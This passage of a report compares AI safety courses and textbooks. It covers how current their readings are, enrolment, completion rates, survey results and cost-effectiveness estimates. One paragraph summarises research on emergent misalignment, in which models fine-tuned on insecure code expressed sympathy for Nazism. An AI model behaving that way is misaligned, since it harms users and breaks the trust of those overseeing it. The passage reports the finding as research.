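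Readers of the textbook get opposing views mainly through Hendrycks's descriptions, whereas BlueDot can assign the opponents' own writing. For a debate on slowing AI development, its governance readings include Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would probably backfire and a 2026 essay by Joe Carlsmith on restraining development for the sake of safety.

A list is also easier to update. BlueDot revised its governance curriculum in September 2026. Of the 30 core readings that AI Safety Montréal lists, 15 date from 2026 and only three from before 2025. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), a participant's record of the course three years earlier, lists five readings for the third week, none of which is among the 30.

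Courses stay current only if someone updates them. The governance list includes the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, while *Unit 3* of BlueDot Impact's technical course uses the card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, revises its list each term, but some changes are small. Between spring and summer 2026, it renamed the unit on AI progress and kept the one-line description word for word.

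When a company releases a new model, the textbook's general frameworks, such as game theory, stay current, but its facts about what models do can go out of date and need the kind of update that the Coursera course offers.

### Three recent subjects

Whether a curriculum covers emergent misalignment is a good test of how current it is, because the paper appeared in February 2025. *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) described models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code. The models then expressed sympathy for Nazism and other extreme views, although the examples contained only code. Evans suggested that the training rewards malice in one area and nothing pushes the model to stay well behaved elsewhere.

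The textbook is older than the paper on emergent misalignment, so its material on emergence explains that training can have unexpected effects but not that training on insecure code can have this one. Hendrycks describes the Coursera course only as three broad modules, so it is unclear whether it covers the result. In BlueDot's technical course, no reading in Unit 1 or Unit 3 has emergent misalignment in its title, so participants probably encounter it in the unit on training, if at all. In 2025, Harvard students had to reproduce the result before they could enrol. None of the first six lectures of autumn 2026 has emergent misalignment in its title.

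The idea of using AI to do AI research is much older than the evidence on it. The textbook has no section on the subject, though a reader would look for it under "Speed of AI Development" or "Growth". It would also fit in the first Coursera module, which covers what drives AI progress. BlueDot has a whole governance unit on it, with readings from 2025 and 2026 on how fast such research could go and what governments could do about it. Barak devoted the sixth lecture to it in 2025, with readings for and against a rapid takeoff. In 2026 it was the fourth lecture, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as speakers.

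The lists are clearly better for events of the past year. BlueDot's governance course opens with a case study of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. BlueDot's students even encounter Hendrycks's own later work more directly than readers of his textbook do, because the unit on AI research includes "Superintelligence Strategy", which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in 2025.

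## Who uses the courses and what their results show

### Enrolment and adoption

BlueDot Impact has taught many more people than CAIS, and says it has trained over 10,000 since 2022. Its publication *The Future of AI* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the European Commission and NATO among the employers of BlueDot alumni, but doesn't give the number of alumni at each.

The first AISES course had 240 participants, according to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) newsletter *AISN #45* (2024). By late June 2025 the total had passed 500, according to *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a mailing-list post by Smith (2025), a programme manager at CAIS. These figures don't show how many people finished, and they exclude anyone who read the free book without taking the course. At the University of Freiburg, Joschka Boedecker and Shengchao Yan organised a seminar in the winter of 2025–26, *Introduction to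 AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. It has the same title as the textbook, which suggests that they used the book.

AISIG, a student group independent of the university in Groningen, the Netherlands, taught the older AI Safety Fundamentals curriculum to more than 40 people over two years before switching to AISES for 2024–25. It chose AISES for its broader scope, which included malicious use, accidents and enfeeblement (people's growing dependence on AI). It had no results from AISES to compare when it made the choice. AISIG then divided its students into a technical and a governance cohort and gave the technical one extra sessions on subjects such as interpretability and adversarial attacks.

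AI Safety Collab considered CAIS's material but left it out of its spring 2025 round. ENAIS, a European network, runs the scheme and takes on much of the local groups' administration. *AI Safety Collab 2025* (Evander H., gergo and ENAIS, 2025), the plan for the year, offered groups a choice of CAIS's curriculum, BlueDot's or the AI Safety Atlas. When sign-ups opened for the spring round, the scheme offered only the Atlas, for a technical track, and BlueDot's curriculum, for a policy track. The organisers gave no reason. They had asked groups for feedback on the plan, so perhaps few groups wanted AISES, or perhaps three curricula were too many to support.

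ENAIS kept the same pair in summer 2025. For the following winter, it offered only the Atlas and cut the discussions from eight weeks to four (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025, *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*).

| Round | Curriculum | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | Atlas material | 63 in Germany |
| Summer 2024 | Atlas material | 60 in Germany |
| Spring 2025 | Atlas (technical) or BlueDot (policy) | 236 |
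| Summer 2025 | Atlas (technical) or BlueDot (governance) | Not established |
| Winter 2026 | Atlas | Not established |

The curricula in the first two rows come from CeSIA, which lists both rounds among the courses that used its material. The organisers of AIS Collab Germany recommended established readings such as BlueDot's "until the custom textbook matures". That textbook was probably the Atlas, so they seem to have had doubts about CeSIA's material.

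The scheme's page now advertises the Better Futures Fellowship, a programme on how to make the future go well if humanity survives. Applicants should already know the field, and the fellowship's *Applications Open* states that it isn't an introductory AI safety course. It is unclear whether ENAIS plans another introductory round. The organisers count 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 earlier rounds of various AI safety courses.

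CeSIA lists 31 completed courses that used the Atlas, some from before the book had its name. Fifteen were ML4Good bootcamps in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Student and local groups ran most of the rest, and five of those groups took part in AI Safety Collab, so the list counts some participants twice. In Dubai, AI Safety UAE's *Literacy Working Group* has used the Atlas for an in-person course of at most ten people. Other organisers prefer BlueDot's material. *Intro to AI Safety Seminar (Spring 2026)*, for example, is the plan for an eight-week seminar adapted from two BlueDot courses.

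### Completion and ratings

In ML Safety Scholars, 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. All 63 graduates filled in an anonymous survey, because CAIS held back the last part of their stipend until they confirmed they had done so. Of these graduates, 44 said the programme had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and one said it had made them see it as less important.

The survey left out the dropouts, a bias Woodside acknowledged, but even if none of them had changed their mind, 44 of 104 students (42%) would have come to think AI safety more important. A bigger worry is that some students may have changed their minds because they had read mostly one side of the argument. Woodside wrote afterwards that the course should have included more counterarguments to the case for AI risk. The graduates weren't representative either, since women's odds of dropping out were about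 5.5 times men's (80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12).

In BlueDot's June 2024 alignment course, 50% of participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March 2024 and 17% in February 2023 (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*). BlueDot had started keeping people in the same group for the project phase, and gave them templates and weekly goals. Judges rated 56% of the submitted projects as high-quality, up from 42%, so 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project. But BlueDot had also changed how it recruited judges, so different standards may explain part of the rise in ratings. Attendance at session 8 fell from 71% in March to 67% in June, and Jones suspected that the extra week of the course was responsible.

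BlueDot would rather measure whether its graduates do more good, but Jones explained that this is hard to observe and can take years to show, so the team uses attendance, ratings and projects as proxies. These could all improve without any graduate doing more good. Jones also drew on interviews and the projects themselves. Participants remembered the main techniques well, but he thought the course had done an "okay, but not excellent" job of motivating them and building their skills.

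Completion rates also depend on who counts as a participant. AI Safety Collab advertised a 63% completion rate in 2025. That matches the German round of summer 2024, in which 38 of the 60 people who attended at least one session completed the course. As a share of the 82 people the organisers had accepted, the rate was 46%. In winter 2023, 30 of 63 people finished (48%). By December 2025, ENAIS and colleagues reported a 54% rate for recent cohorts.

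The scheme's advertised satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10 is also puzzling, because German participants gave only 7.8 and about 7 when asked whether they would recommend the course. The organisers may have used the German winter score for the feeling of community, which was 8.9, or data from other countries.

In Harvard's standard end-of-term survey of Barak's course (Harvard, 2025), 35 of the 65 enrolled students rated the course overall. Their mean rating was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Feedback on students' work scored lower, at 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68. If the other 30 students had given an average overall rating of 3.5, the class mean would have been 4.0, about the same as the department's. Some students in other courses don't reply either, so it is unknown whether the missing ratings make Barak's course look better or worse relative to the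 department.

The written comments are more useful for planning a similar course. One student complained that the course presented the AI industry's safety research "as gospel" and that putting almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Others wanted more technical lectures or an earlier start on the projects. Rinberg sent a second survey, which 21 of 69 students answered, and used ChatGPT to summarise the replies for *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*. Some students were now planning safety research, while for others the course had confirmed an existing interest.

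### BlueDot's study of its 2022 course

BlueDot went further than these surveys and looked up what its former students were doing about two years later. It had offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants and spent £440 per student. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* compares two points in time.

To estimate how many people were already working on AI safety at the start, BlueDot staff read each person's application, including their CV or LinkedIn profile, experience and career plans. They judged that 18 people, or 5%, were. To estimate the number at the later date, they searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs, and surveyed the alumni in January 2024. They counted 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time. BlueDot reports this as 37% of the cohort, although 123 of 342 is closer to 36%.

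The increase was therefore 105 people. Of these, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety and had at least tentative plans, so BlueDot claimed only to have helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that they had entered the field because of the course. These 20 people are the counterfactual effect, about 6% of the 342 students. At £440 per student, the course cost about £7,500 for each extra person in the field.

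The figure of 20 could easily be too high. BlueDot first wrote that "most of" the 20 would not otherwise be working in AI safety, but counted all 20 in its conclusion. People with no interest in the field in January 2022 also had other reasons to become interested over the next two years, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Alumni could only guess what they would have done without the course, and they were answering questions from the people who had taught them for free. If the true number were 10, the cost per extra person would double to about £15,000.

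It could also be too low. Applicants to an AI safety course have a reason to say they want to work in AI safety, so some of the 85 may have been less committed than they sounded. Others may have wanted such a job but would never have found one without the course.

BlueDot could have narrowed the range by looking up the 108 applicants who didn't get a place. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would have been imperfect, but it would have given some idea of how many people enter the field without the course. The 2022 result is also weak evidence about BlueDot's present courses, which have different readings and more experienced facilitators. In 2022 the team didn't know who attended each session.

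### CAIS's cost-effectiveness model

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried to estimate how much research its student programmes would produce. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. CAIS weights other work against this standard, counting a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist.

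In CAIS's simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and then works for 58 years. Without the programme they would have worked on topics of no relevance to safety. The calculation is:

10 students × 0.02 × 58 years = 11.6 QARYs

That comes to 58 QARYs per million dollars. The full model also includes the students' ability, the relevance of their research with and without the programme, their productivity at each age, and the chance that they leave AI. It discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so a year of work done a decade from now counts about a tenth as much as a year done today. CAIS reasoned that early researchers have more influence because new research topics often start small and grow exponentially.

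| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Funding a doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Funding a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

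The Atlas Fellowship was a programme for high school students and is unrelated to the AI Safety Atlas. CAIS valued the scientist's single year at 84 QARYs because it assumed the scientist was ten times as able as average and worked on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

ML Safety Scholars scored badly mainly because CAIS thought it would have little effect on the relevance of its students' later research. Adjusting for productivity, people leaving AI and delay cut its score from 1,000 to 19 QARYs per million dollars. The other programmes' scores also fell, so the ranking changed much less than the scores did.

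CAIS called the inputs "first-pass guesses" and warned against treating the results as a verdict. The relevance weights are the most fragile, since CAIS said that two plausible views of which research matters could give results a thousand times apart. One reader asked which inputs came from CAIS's opinions and which from evidence the programmes had gathered, which matters a great deal because CAIS was scoring its own work. CAIS did give its own programme, ML Safety Scholars, a low score. It had already replaced it with Intro to ML Safety, which it expected to be more cost-effective but didn't model. The analysis predates AISES, and a measure that counts only technical research would miss most of what AISES is for.

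### Why the results don't give a ranking

ML Safety Scholars graduated about 61% of its students, while half of BlueDot's June 2024 participants submitted a project. These rates are weak evidence of which course was better taught, because the students' circumstances differed. CAIS paid its students for close to full-time study, and most graduates said they wouldn't have taken part without the money. BlueDot's participants took a free course alongside their other commitments. Harvard's high rating is also hard to compare, since it came from students who had completed a demanding application to get in.

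The evaluations covered different kinds of students and used different measures. Harvard asked students what they thought of the course, Jones counted projects, and the 2022 study counted jobs. None of them gave students from two curricula the same test. Apart from Harvard's official survey, the evaluations came from people who had made or run the courses. Several of these people were frank about weaknesses, but they still chose what to measure and when.

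AISES can't be included in the comparison because there appears to be no published study of its outcomes. The Center for AI Safety displays the best projects from two cohorts, but these don't show what a typical participant learned.

Organisers with more suitable applicants than places could gather better evidence with little extra effort. They could choose participants by lottery, then follow both those admitted and those turned away for a few years. The two groups would tend to be similar in talent and motivation, so organisers could compare their outcomes instead of asking participants to imagine their lives without the course.

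### Whether the courses reach only the convinced

Critics could object that these courses mostly teach people who already believe AI is dangerous, and that the organizers then take credit for what those people do next. BlueDot's 2022 figures largely support this objection. Of the 123 alumni working in AI safety, 103 had worked in the field before the course or already wanted to. ML Safety Scholars advertised through effective altruism groups and forums, and CAIS admitted few students from outside that movement. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, CAIS itself had made a similar complaint about earlier resources.

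But people who take a problem seriously can still change their minds about how serious it is, or need help finding work on it. 44 of the ML Safety Scholars graduates changed their minds in this way about how serious the problem is. Some participants clearly weren't convinced. Jones found that a common failure in 2024 was participants not grasping the impact of catastrophic risks. By then BlueDot was paying to reach strangers, at about £228 per accepted application through LinkedIn and £345 through Twitter. At Harvard, one student who wasn't very worried about AI risk praised the course but didn't plan to move entirely into safety research.

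AIS Collab Germany has the most direct data on whether a course brings in new people. About half of the survey respondents from its winter 2023 course and a quarter of those from its summer 2024 course said they wouldn't otherwise have engaged with AI safety. Only about 18 people answered the first survey and 8 the second, so the quarter may be just two people. The organisers called the results indicative and recommended more outreach beyond effective altruism, for instance in computer science and political science.

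CAIS tried that kind of outreach when Edson advertised AISES to political scientists, many of whom may have had no settled view of AI risk. CAIS hasn't published what its students believed when they started, so readers can't tell how many of them the course persuaded.
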